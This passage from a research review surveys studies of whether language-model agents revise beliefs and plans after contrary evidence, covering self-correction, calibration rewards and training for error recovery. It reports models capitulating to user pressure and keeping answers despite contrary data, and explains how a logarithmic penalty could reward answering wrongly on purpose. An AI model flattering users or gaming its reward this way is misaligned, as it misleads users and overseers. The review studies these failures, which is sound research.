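The model could therefore revise a plan after it had failed an explicit check and been asked whether the plan was still workable, but it often didn't adjust on its own when a click had no effect. Its mistakes also differed from those in Wang's runs. Many of the web plans failed because the model had guessed a site's layout wrong, which became clear after a few minutes on the site, whereas a false belief about the answer to a research question can persist however many new pages an agent visits.

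### Research agents and unwelcome results

An agent that does scientific research should be especially ready to revise its ideas, since experiments are meant to test them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, such as identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a change of belief and so on. On 25 runs, its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time.

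Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the sampled runs and never changed a belief in 71%. In 26%, they revised a belief because a result had refuted it. The first two figures overstate how often agents wrongly kept to their plans. A run counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, whether or not that result went against its hypothesis, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Evidence went unused most often (82%) in routine procedures such as running a simulation, where many results need no response. The rate was still 60% in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, where ignoring evidence is harder to excuse.

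*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found a similar pattern in one research agent, which went from hypotheses to tests to results to more hypotheses without ever stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol made the agent record its beliefs, it did update them, but the evidence overturned none of the hypotheses it had rated highly at the start. Either those hypotheses deserved their ratings or the agent had not tested them severely enough. To tell which, researchers would have to give the agent convincing hypotheses that they knew to be false.

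Agents sometimes overlook evidence, so their willingness to revise is never tested. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), ready-made summaries of how results varied across conditions helped agents propose explanations. Having agents write down their own findings, and what might disprove them, helped much less, because an agent can't record a pattern it has overlooked.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the evidence themselves, so they did not have to judge what an agent should have concluded. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, or how cell populations differ. In one version of the data they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in another they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistical check. The agents used recent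 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was absent from the data and chose it as "the only option left". That can be a sensible guess on a multiple-choice question. Reversed evidence is a better test because the data support a different answer. The Claude agents gave that different answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

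Most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with known biology, and reversals that looked biologically ordinary changed the answer only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. So the agents were probably not just distrusting data that contradict well-known biology, as a scientist might. For the ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The accuracy of models given no data fell from 87% to 27%, so they could no longer answer from memory. With the codes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had been able to analyse the data all along, but what they already knew about the genes often decided the answer.

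Many of the agents that kept the original answer after a reversal also seem to have noticed the mismatch. The agent reported that the data fully supported its answer in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of runs where it switched. This is some of the best evidence that current agents can notice contrary data and still not act on it. However, the belief they kept came from their training and was true of real cells. A hypothesis that an agent forms during a run has less support and might be easier to give up.

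## Whether models can change their minds for the right reasons

An agent that gave way to every objection would abandon correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. In the date example, the agent should doubt its diagnosis if the shop still shows the wrong day, but it should not abandon a correct diagnosis just because a user asks whether it is sure. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities with single questions rather than long runs, and they began by asking models to check their own work.

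### Asking a model to review its answer

In 2023 several teams reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again. They found that the gains disappeared without outside help.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
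|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The earlier teams had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But a model that can change only its wrong answers can't lower its score, and even random changes would raise it. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself, it kept about three-quarters of its mathematics answers, and its changes made right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

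The wording of the request also mattered. After one review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% in mathematics when asked to report any serious problems, and 58.0% when asked to verify its answer and explain. Models often report a problem when the prompt suggests there is one, so some of the drop in accuracy probably came from going along with that suggestion. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise found that models' performance dropped when a user challenged their answers.

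### Errors that models can fix but don't

To correct itself, a model has to notice an error and then repair it. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes research in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple cases, and which identified this as a main reason self-correction fails. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can't fill a gap in its knowledge by criticising itself.

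Yet models sometimes leave an error alone although they know enough to fix it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Some errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

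Fourteen models that don't reason before answering recovered from errors in their own replies 64.5% less often, on average, than from errors in users' messages. This relative drop is called the blind spot. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models had the knowledge they needed to correct themselves.

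Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate who made the error from where it appears, so it doesn't show that models protect their own work. When the error was in its own reply, the model had just written what looked like a finished answer, and the natural continuation was to stop, whereas an error in the user's message required a new reply that said something about it. An agent's old mistakes are usually in earlier turns, followed by new observations, so its blind spot could be smaller.

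Planted errors may also be easier to correct than real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the rest.

### What reasoning models changed

Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning. When an error was planted in its reply, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" while reasoning was off raised the rate to 79.3%. Tsui thinks the cause is training data. The typical example in several ordinary training sets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two large collections of reasoning text contain 30 and 170.

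Reasoning models re-examine their answers much more often than they correct them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The extra text made up between 17% and 48% of the models' output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

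Still, this is progress since 2023, when reviewing an answer usually made it worse. Kang and colleagues also didn't count errors that a model corrected before its first answer, and a model that is usually right has few errors left to find. More worryingly, the models re-examined their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where more of the answers were wrong.

A model can become more or less critical without getting better at finding errors. In *LUCID* (2026), a small GPT-5 model judged whether steps in mathematical solutions were sound, before and after feedback. On 84 sound and 84 unsound steps, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%, or two more correct judgements out of 168. Accuracy rose much more on the full set, but 91.6% of those steps were sound, so the model could improve its score just by calling more steps sound.

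Outside feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 made only limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns on hard mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. Newer models may do better.

### Stubborn and suggestible at the same time

In the quiz about the latitudes of cities, Kumaran and colleagues could completely hide a model's first answer from it, which researchers can't do with people. This let them measure the model's attachment to its first answer separately from its sensitivity to criticism. After answering, the model received advice that agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

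Suppose the model's confidence in its first answer is c, and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence in that answer should become

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%. In general, the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

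With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreement. If the first ratio applied to the example, confidence would fall from 80% to 37% and the model would switch. Kumaran and colleagues also estimated the confidence below which Gemma changed its answer more than half the time:

| Adviser's accuracy | An ideal judge switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
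|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information. After hearing from such an adviser, Gemma still usually abandoned answers it had held with 70% confidence, though some of these changes were due to chance.

Seeing its first answer made Gemma much firmer. It changed its mind after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. The table shows how far its final confidence in the first answer was above (+) or below (−) the ideal:

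| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 points | +21.0 points |
| Agrees | +5.1 points | +9.0 points |
| Disagrees | −30.0 points | +8.6 points |

The last figure combines two larger errors that partly cancel, so it looks like mild stubbornness. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence too much, and the opposing advice then lowered it too much. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, the researchers found that Gemma's confidence moved twice as far as it should have. Someone who tested only that condition could conclude that the model needed to be more open to criticism, when it was already overreacting to it.

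When the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. Showing Gemma its first answer made it more likely to keep that answer, but not when Kumaran and colleagues credited the answer to another model. Changing who was credited made no such difference in Xiao and Yu's dead-end experiment, where the agent had done none of the recorded work itself.

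### What logic requires of a change of mind

Bayes' theorem deals with degrees of belief, while a separate tradition in logic deals with beliefs that a reasoner either accepts or doesn't. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard account of that tradition in 1985, which logicians call AGM after their initials. Under AGM's rules, a reasoner who revises their beliefs accepts the new information, keeps their beliefs consistent if the new information is itself consistent, and adds nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new information together.

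These rules often leave open which belief to give up. After the rewrite in the date example, the agent believes that the formatter was the only fault, that its rewrite is correct and that the shop is running the new code. Then it sees the wrong day again, so at least one of these beliefs must be false. In AGM, the reasoner ranks beliefs by how "entrenched" they are and gives up the least entrenched first. Entrenchment here is just an order of preference and doesn't imply that the reasoner is being stubborn.

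The agent gave up its belief that the shop was running the new code, and blamed an old copy in the cache. The revision was logical. The agent's mistake was to rank an untested diagnosis above its other beliefs, and the AGM rules don't determine which beliefs should rank highest. A reasoner can therefore follow all the rules and still defend a bad plan for a long time by giving up some other belief after each failure.

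The rule that a reasoner must accept new information is also a problem when the information is a user's mistaken claim. Logicians have developed versions of belief revision without this rule. One is the "credibility-limited" revision in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), which lets a reasoner reject information that isn't credible enough.

### Dropping a conclusion and keeping one

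A fair test of revision needs cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapted a 1989 psychology experiment by Ruth Byrne. They tell the model that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. One version then adds that she will study late if the library stays open. This suggests that the library might be closed, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late. Another version instead adds that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, which gives no reason to drop the conclusion.

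Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models on cases where a conclusion needed to change and cases where it still held. The best averaged only around 50% across the two, about the same as a model that never changed its mind would score. Models that were better at updating tended to be worse at keeping a conclusion that still held.

The expected answers are open to dispute, however, because the question is what "necessarily" follows, and in strict logic the first two statements still imply that she will study late. Most people don't interpret the statements that way. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that only 38% of people in Byrne's experiment kept the conclusion after hearing the statement about the library being open. Some of the models that Wilie and colleagues counted as inflexible may just have answered the question literally.

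Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, used clearer logic problems and scored inertia (the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when it should change them) separately from over-flipping (the share that it changes when it should keep them). Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had 60% inertia and no over-flipping. An even smaller model answered "uncertain" to everything after the problems changed, which counted as correct in some cases. Dhanda used only 20 or 30 problems per model, so the percentages are rough.

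Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found the opposite error in ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws that priority, but B is still the right choice if B also has the highest score.

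| | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46.7% correct | 93.1% correct |
| After a brief written reason | 74.5% correct | 91.8% correct |

All the models had chosen correctly before the withdrawal. Many then dropped B even though the scores still favoured it, and some of their written reasons suggest they took the withdrawal to mean that B was no longer an option. Across this task and three others, prompting five of the models to re-examine the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same.

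Dhanda's small models were too slow to revise their answers and Park's were too quick, although both studies included Qwen3-4B. The way the studies presented the changed facts may explain some of the difference. Dhanda gave the models an edited list of facts, while Park and colleagues left the original facts in place and announced that one no longer applied. That announcement draws attention to the change and may suggest that the answer should change too.

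*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) revealed facts one at a time about things with invented names, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Nearly all of the nine models, which included GPT-5.1, handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that defeated it. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but inertia would look the same, since a model that never changes its answer is right whenever the new fact supports it. Several models correctly said that a fact weakened the conclusion but still kept the conclusion, which fits the view that agents fail to act on what they know.

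### Giving way to pressure

Capitulation means giving up a right answer because someone objects, and it is the opposite error to ignoring evidence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of models' answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials.

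Losing some confidence after an objection can be reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and users ask "Are you sure?" three times as often after wrong answers as after right ones. The question should then lower the model's confidence to 57%, because the odds in favour of its answer fall from 4:1 to 4:3. The model should check its answer again if it can, but it has no reason to switch. If the user asks a second time without learning anything new, its confidence shouldn't fall further.

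Whether a model can check a claim seems to matter more than how the user pushes it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight current models, mostly with reasoning off, under 13 pressure conditions. The models almost always stood by well-established facts. On puzzles, they accepted a wrong answer more often when it took more clues to refute it. Plain repetition led them to accept the user's claim 15.0% of the time, slightly more than emotional appeals or bad arguments did.

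An agent with tools can test a claim that a chatbot can only consider. If a user insists that the date fault is in the storage code, the agent can open the file. But the check has to be able to show that the user is wrong. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, some agents searched for the wrong name a user had suggested and mostly found pages that supported it.

Models change their answers for reasons besides pleasing users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that they also moved towards claims the prompt did not present as the user's belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. If sycophancy and learning from context depend on the same process, training a model to keep its position could also make it slower to accept good evidence.

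### Why counting changed minds isn't enough

Suppose two models each answer 100 two-option questions and get 70 right. A user then challenges every answer, and both models change 30 answers. The first changes exactly its 30 wrong answers and ends with 100 right. The second changes 30 at random, losing 21 right answers and fixing 9 wrong ones, so it ends with 58 right.

Checking which answers were right separates these two models, but it doesn't show why a model changed a particular answer. A model may reach the right answer because a manager demanded it, while ignoring the test result that came with the demand. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separated the two influences by testing a model on the same claim with evidence, pressure, both or neither. In the pressure condition, someone with an interest in the outcome urges a conclusion without adding any relevant facts.

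Here is an invented example of a model's estimates that a patient needs antibiotics:

| | No pressure | Pressure to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 40% | 55% |
| New evidence for an infection | 70% | 80% |

Evidence adds 30 points without pressure and 25 with it, an average of 27.5. Pressure adds 15 points without evidence and 10 with it, an average of 12.5. Someone who saw only the first and last estimates couldn't tell how much of the 40-point rise was justified.

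Guo and Cui ran their main test on two small models in 36 scenarios. They also measured how much pressure changed answers in either direction, because large changes in opposite directions can average to zero. When they gave models instructions such as to resist pressure, sometimes the answer stopped changing, but sometimes it moved away from the conclusion being urged, which means pressure was still influencing it.

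Researchers could run the same test on an agent in the middle of a task. In the date example, they could pause the run after the rewrite and continue it in four copies. The first would receive a log showing that the storage code saves times without a time zone. The second would receive a message from a manager insisting that the storage code is at fault. The third would receive both, and the fourth neither. The researchers would record whether each copy opened the storage file and whether any change in its diagnosis came before or after it read the file. They would also need a matching set of runs in which the formatter was at fault and the manager was wrong, because otherwise an agent that always obeyed the manager would look open-minded.

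## Training agents to stay open to contrary evidence

Developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score is usually 1 if the finished program passes hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. The agent in the date example would therefore score 0 for its fix whether it had reported 95% confidence or 5%. Admitting that it couldn't find the fault would also score 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. Training only on success thus encourages guessing without directly rewarding an agent for reporting doubt.

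Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to change course when that leads to success. *BODHI* (2026) put models in about 2,500 dead ends, where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate another model's output gave the reversing move an average probability of 0.7%. After reinforcement learning on correct results, this rose to 15.4%, but the model still mostly chose moves that could not work.

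### Rewarding an honest forecast

To reward honest doubt, developers can use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best average score when it reports the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose the true chance is 30%. A model that always reports 90% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. A model that always reports 30% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. No other report has a lower average penalty, because the remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome.

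In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. Its average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. That reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules don't preserve the incentive to choose that answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average even when the model reports 30%, while an answer the model knows is wrong, reported at 0%, earns 0. The model would therefore earn a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty creates a milder form of the same problem, since the 30% answer would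 then earn 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average.

Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed to answer them. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training (62.1% against 63.0%), but calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with ordinary training. In all these tests, the model gave a single answer to each question and stated its confidence after it had finished reasoning.

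### Forecasts at every step

Hathidara applied the same idea to whole runs. At each step t, the agent writes an action and a confidence cₜ, which should match the chance that the run will eventually succeed given the history so far:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it acted in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times (six here) and compares each attempt with the group's average. Every step in an attempt gets the credit

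A = (Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

where r is mostly the Brier reward, 1 − (cₜ − Y)², plus a small bonus for writing the confidence in the right format. The six outcomes supply the labels.

Hathidara compared only certain steps, to separate foresight from the effects of task difficulty and run length. The trained column in the table gives the range across four reward variants.

| AUROC over the first three steps | Untrained | Trained |
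|---|---|---|
| Any successful run against any failed run | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, using each task's average confidence | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Using only the step number | 0.499 | 0.499–0.500 |

The first row improved clearly for all four variants, and that improvement can't be due to step numbers. But the agent did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara also found no clear change over the whole run when he compared only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so these comparisons could have missed a modest gain.

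The agent mainly learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. Before training, it reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step on all 64 tasks in a check where it always chose its most probable output. After training, its first-step confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones better, with an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.700, up from 0.562, even though it had not yet seen the result of any action.

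Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 after training, but an agent could have had almost no calibration error by reporting a 5.7% chance of success at every step. This is because failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. That constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents (lower is better). Over the first three steps, where 20.1% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained agents did somewhat better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 against 0.161.

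Some of the remaining overconfidence came from the reward. To keep confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%, the simplest variant added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the agent's reported confidence. This bonus is highest at 50%. With it, the reported confidence that maximizes expected reward for a true chance p is (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% when p is 5.7%. The agent trained this way averaged 16%. Two variants that instead rewarded distance from the group's average confidence averaged about 8%.

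Results from a second environment, the text-adventure game TextWorld, are harder to interpret. Training there raised the success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%. At the first step, the trained agent was also better at ranking attempts at the same task, but this advantage faded as runs went on. Over the first three steps, the untrained agent, the trained agent and an agent rewarded only for its format all had AUROCs between 0.476 and 0.517 for this ranking, which is close to chance.

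### Forecasting failure and carrying on

After training, the agent was better at predicting its failures, but its success rate on ALFWorld did not improve. It was about 20% before training and 19% to 20% afterwards. A supervisor could use the predictions to take over some tasks, but the predictions did not lead the agent to a better plan.

Hathidara's earlier experiments show more clearly that an agent can forecast well without being open to changing its plan. The agent learned from recorded runs, and half of its maximum reward, before a small optional bonus, was for writing the same action as the recording, even if the recorded run had failed. In the shopping environment, WebShop, about 65% of the training data came from failed runs. The reward therefore trained the agent to repeat the next step of a failing run while reporting low confidence in it. Its forecasts on WebShop improved greatly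 by the usual measure, AUROC, which rose from 0.462 to 0.850, though the test data contained only about 20 successful steps. In the date example, an agent trained like this might correctly report a 10% chance of success and then add the line that shifts Australian dates by one day.

A Brier reward trains an agent to predict what will happen if it keeps working the way it does now. If developers want the agent to work differently when its plan fails, they have to reward the change itself or make low confidence trigger an action.

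### Practice at correcting mistakes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, the first clearly successful method for training models to correct themselves without outside help. A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had found that reviewing an answer usually made it worse. SCoRe trains a model on its own first and second attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The bigger change was that it learned to leave right answers alone, spoiling 1.4% of them, down from 15.8%.

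Imitation was less effective in the same research. A model trained on fixed pairs of wrong and right answers became good at repairing code it was given, but worse than the original model at correcting its own code. This is probably because training changed the mistakes the model made, so they no longer matched the ones in the fixed pairs.

More recent methods use imitation to teach models what a correction looks like. *LogicTrack* (2026) trains a model on about 6,000 reasoning texts in which a wrong step is followed by a special backtracking marker and a verified continuation. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong tool call and its correction into records of expert runs. In its example, the agent calls a product search with a customer's ID, gets an error message and then calls the right tool. This is useful practice, but an explicit error message is the easiest kind of contrary evidence to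 notice, and the agent in the date example never got one because every command worked and every test passed.

Agents also need to learn how to continue after they backtrack. When a model backtracks in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the software deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note on what went wrong. Learning when to backtrack did not teach the model how to continue from such a note, so the researchers had to add training examples of that too.

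Reinforcement learning can give an agent practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but only if those mistakes occur during training. If an agent misdiagnoses a certain kind of bug in 2% of runs, it gets a chance to recover only once every 50 runs on average. *MiRL* (2026) therefore starts training attempts for command-line agents partway through recorded runs, at points where the agent had already misbehaved. The researchers discard any starting point where they can't restore the files to their state at that moment. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) creates bad starting points by cutting off a correct piece of reasoning and replacing roughly the next tenth of it with a plausible but misleading passage.

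In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) trained small agents to recover from errors during long tasks with tools. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered without help, using GPT-5.6 Terra to find the errors. About 84% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained an error, and it corrected all of its errors in only 14% of those runs.

Their method has four steps.

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and the software looks for places where similar runs split and ended differently, or where one run went in a loop.
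2. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong.
3. The software restores the saved state, and the agent continues with the hint.
4. The algorithm rewards the new actions by how much better the run ended than the original. It removes the hint before updating the model, so the agent learns to act as if it had thought of the correction itself.

In one test after training, the agent had to limit spending to the equivalent of 20,000 yuan. It worked out that this was $2,857.14 but set the limit to $20,000. At the next step it noticed the mistake and corrected the limit, although no error message had appeared.

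Li and Cai's training method raised Qwen3-8B's average task success from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for a standard reinforcement learning method. Recovery improved less. The agent corrected every error in roughly 17% of flawed runs, 2.7 points more than with the standard method, which had hardly changed that share. When Li and Cai left out the recovery practice and changed only how they assigned credit to individual actions, they still got about half of the gain in task success over the standard method.

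The recovery practice also includes few cases where the agent should keep its plan. When runs have different results, the method takes the one with the worst result and has the agent try again from there. If results can only be 0 or 1, a failed run can't get worse, so the algorithm never penalises the new actions for an unwise change. Even if the hint were useless, a second attempt would on average beat the worst of several runs.

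### Rewarding better beliefs

Other researchers train the beliefs that lead an agent to change its plan. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) argues that failures in long tasks often come from persistent misunderstandings more than from poor choices of action, and it rewards an agent's beliefs during the run. This kind of reward has to compare beliefs with the agent's observations, because rewarding agreement with earlier beliefs would train the agent to keep them despite contrary evidence.

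In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 20 Questions. After each answer, they measured bₜ, the probability the model gave to the secret word. Besides a reward for winning, each question earned

0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

so the model got credit for any question whose answer moved it towards the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for one trained mainly on winning. When the researchers allowed 50 questions instead of 20, its lead grew to 26 points. It also did better on tasks it had not trained on, including a murder mystery (by 28.5 points) and simulated customer service (by 11.1).

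This result is the best evidence here that training in one long task can improve how an agent gathers evidence in others. However, the reward is cut off at zero, so the model is rewarded when its belief in the right word rises but not penalized when it falls. A model whose belief goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10% and up to 20% again receives twice as much reward as one whose belief goes to 20% and stays there. Without the cut-off, both would receive the same reward. Auzina and colleagues found that training went worse without the cut-off, and their model repeated fewer questions than the alternative, so there is no sign that it exploited this loophole. When they gave the belief reward five times as much weight, training collapsed.

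Training a model on what actually happened can also be a poor way to teach it how much to update its beliefs. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 70% likely that a traveller will choose flight A, but the traveller picks B. A model trained on the traveller's choice learns to answer B even though the evidence favoured A, whereas one trained on the recommendation of a Bayesian reasoner, a program that updates by Bayes' theorem, learns to answer A.

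*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of training, using models from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. On new examples, the model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on users' real choices. The untrained model was near the chance rate of 33%. When the program-trained model disagreed with the program, it also made more reasonable mistakes. It gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on users' choices.

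Probes on the models' activations showed that the first model's beliefs about users' preferences were closer to the correct ones. Copying those beliefs into the second model improved its recommendations, but not to the first model's level. So the training had changed both what the model believed and how it used its beliefs, which matters if agents often fail to act on what they know. The task is much simpler than a real run, though, because the user's preferences never change, the model doesn't have to look for evidence, and it has no plan to abandon.

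### Learning to look for counterexamples

In the number game that Jhaveri and colleagues adapted from Wason, models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess at the hidden rule. The researchers first tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a property of its last example and test the opposite. After 8, 10, 12, for example, it might try odd numbers. In the other, they told it to find two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for the rest. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. For models that didn't reason, Think-in-Opposites helped slightly and the two-rule prompt hurt slightly.

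They then trained Qwen3 models to behave this way without the prompt. The training data came from 1,600 games with 45 tests each. The models learned to imitate the tests but not the guesses at the rule, and the data included games that the teacher model had failed to solve. These are the results on 80 new games:

| Model and source of its training examples | Success | Tests against its guess, per ten that fitted |
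|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, own games with the prompt | 35% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, games by Qwen3-32B without the prompt | 44% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, games by Qwen3-32B with the prompt | 59% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, own games with the prompt | 64% | 3.3 |

Much of the small model's largest gain came from imitating a larger, stronger model. The small model gained 23 points from imitating the larger model's normal play, and another 15 when the larger model had the prompt.

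Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the habit transferred to a game in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. Training only on numbers raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 57% to 77%, while the prompt without any training raised it to 86%. The smaller model showed no detectable gain in this game, whichever examples it was trained on.

They also gave the models hard mathematics problems and up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On one set of problems, the small model eventually solved 60% after training, up from 33%. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong only when it was, so a model that had merely become quicker to drop its answers would also have done better. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone wrongly rejects a right answer.

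### When more revision makes an agent worse

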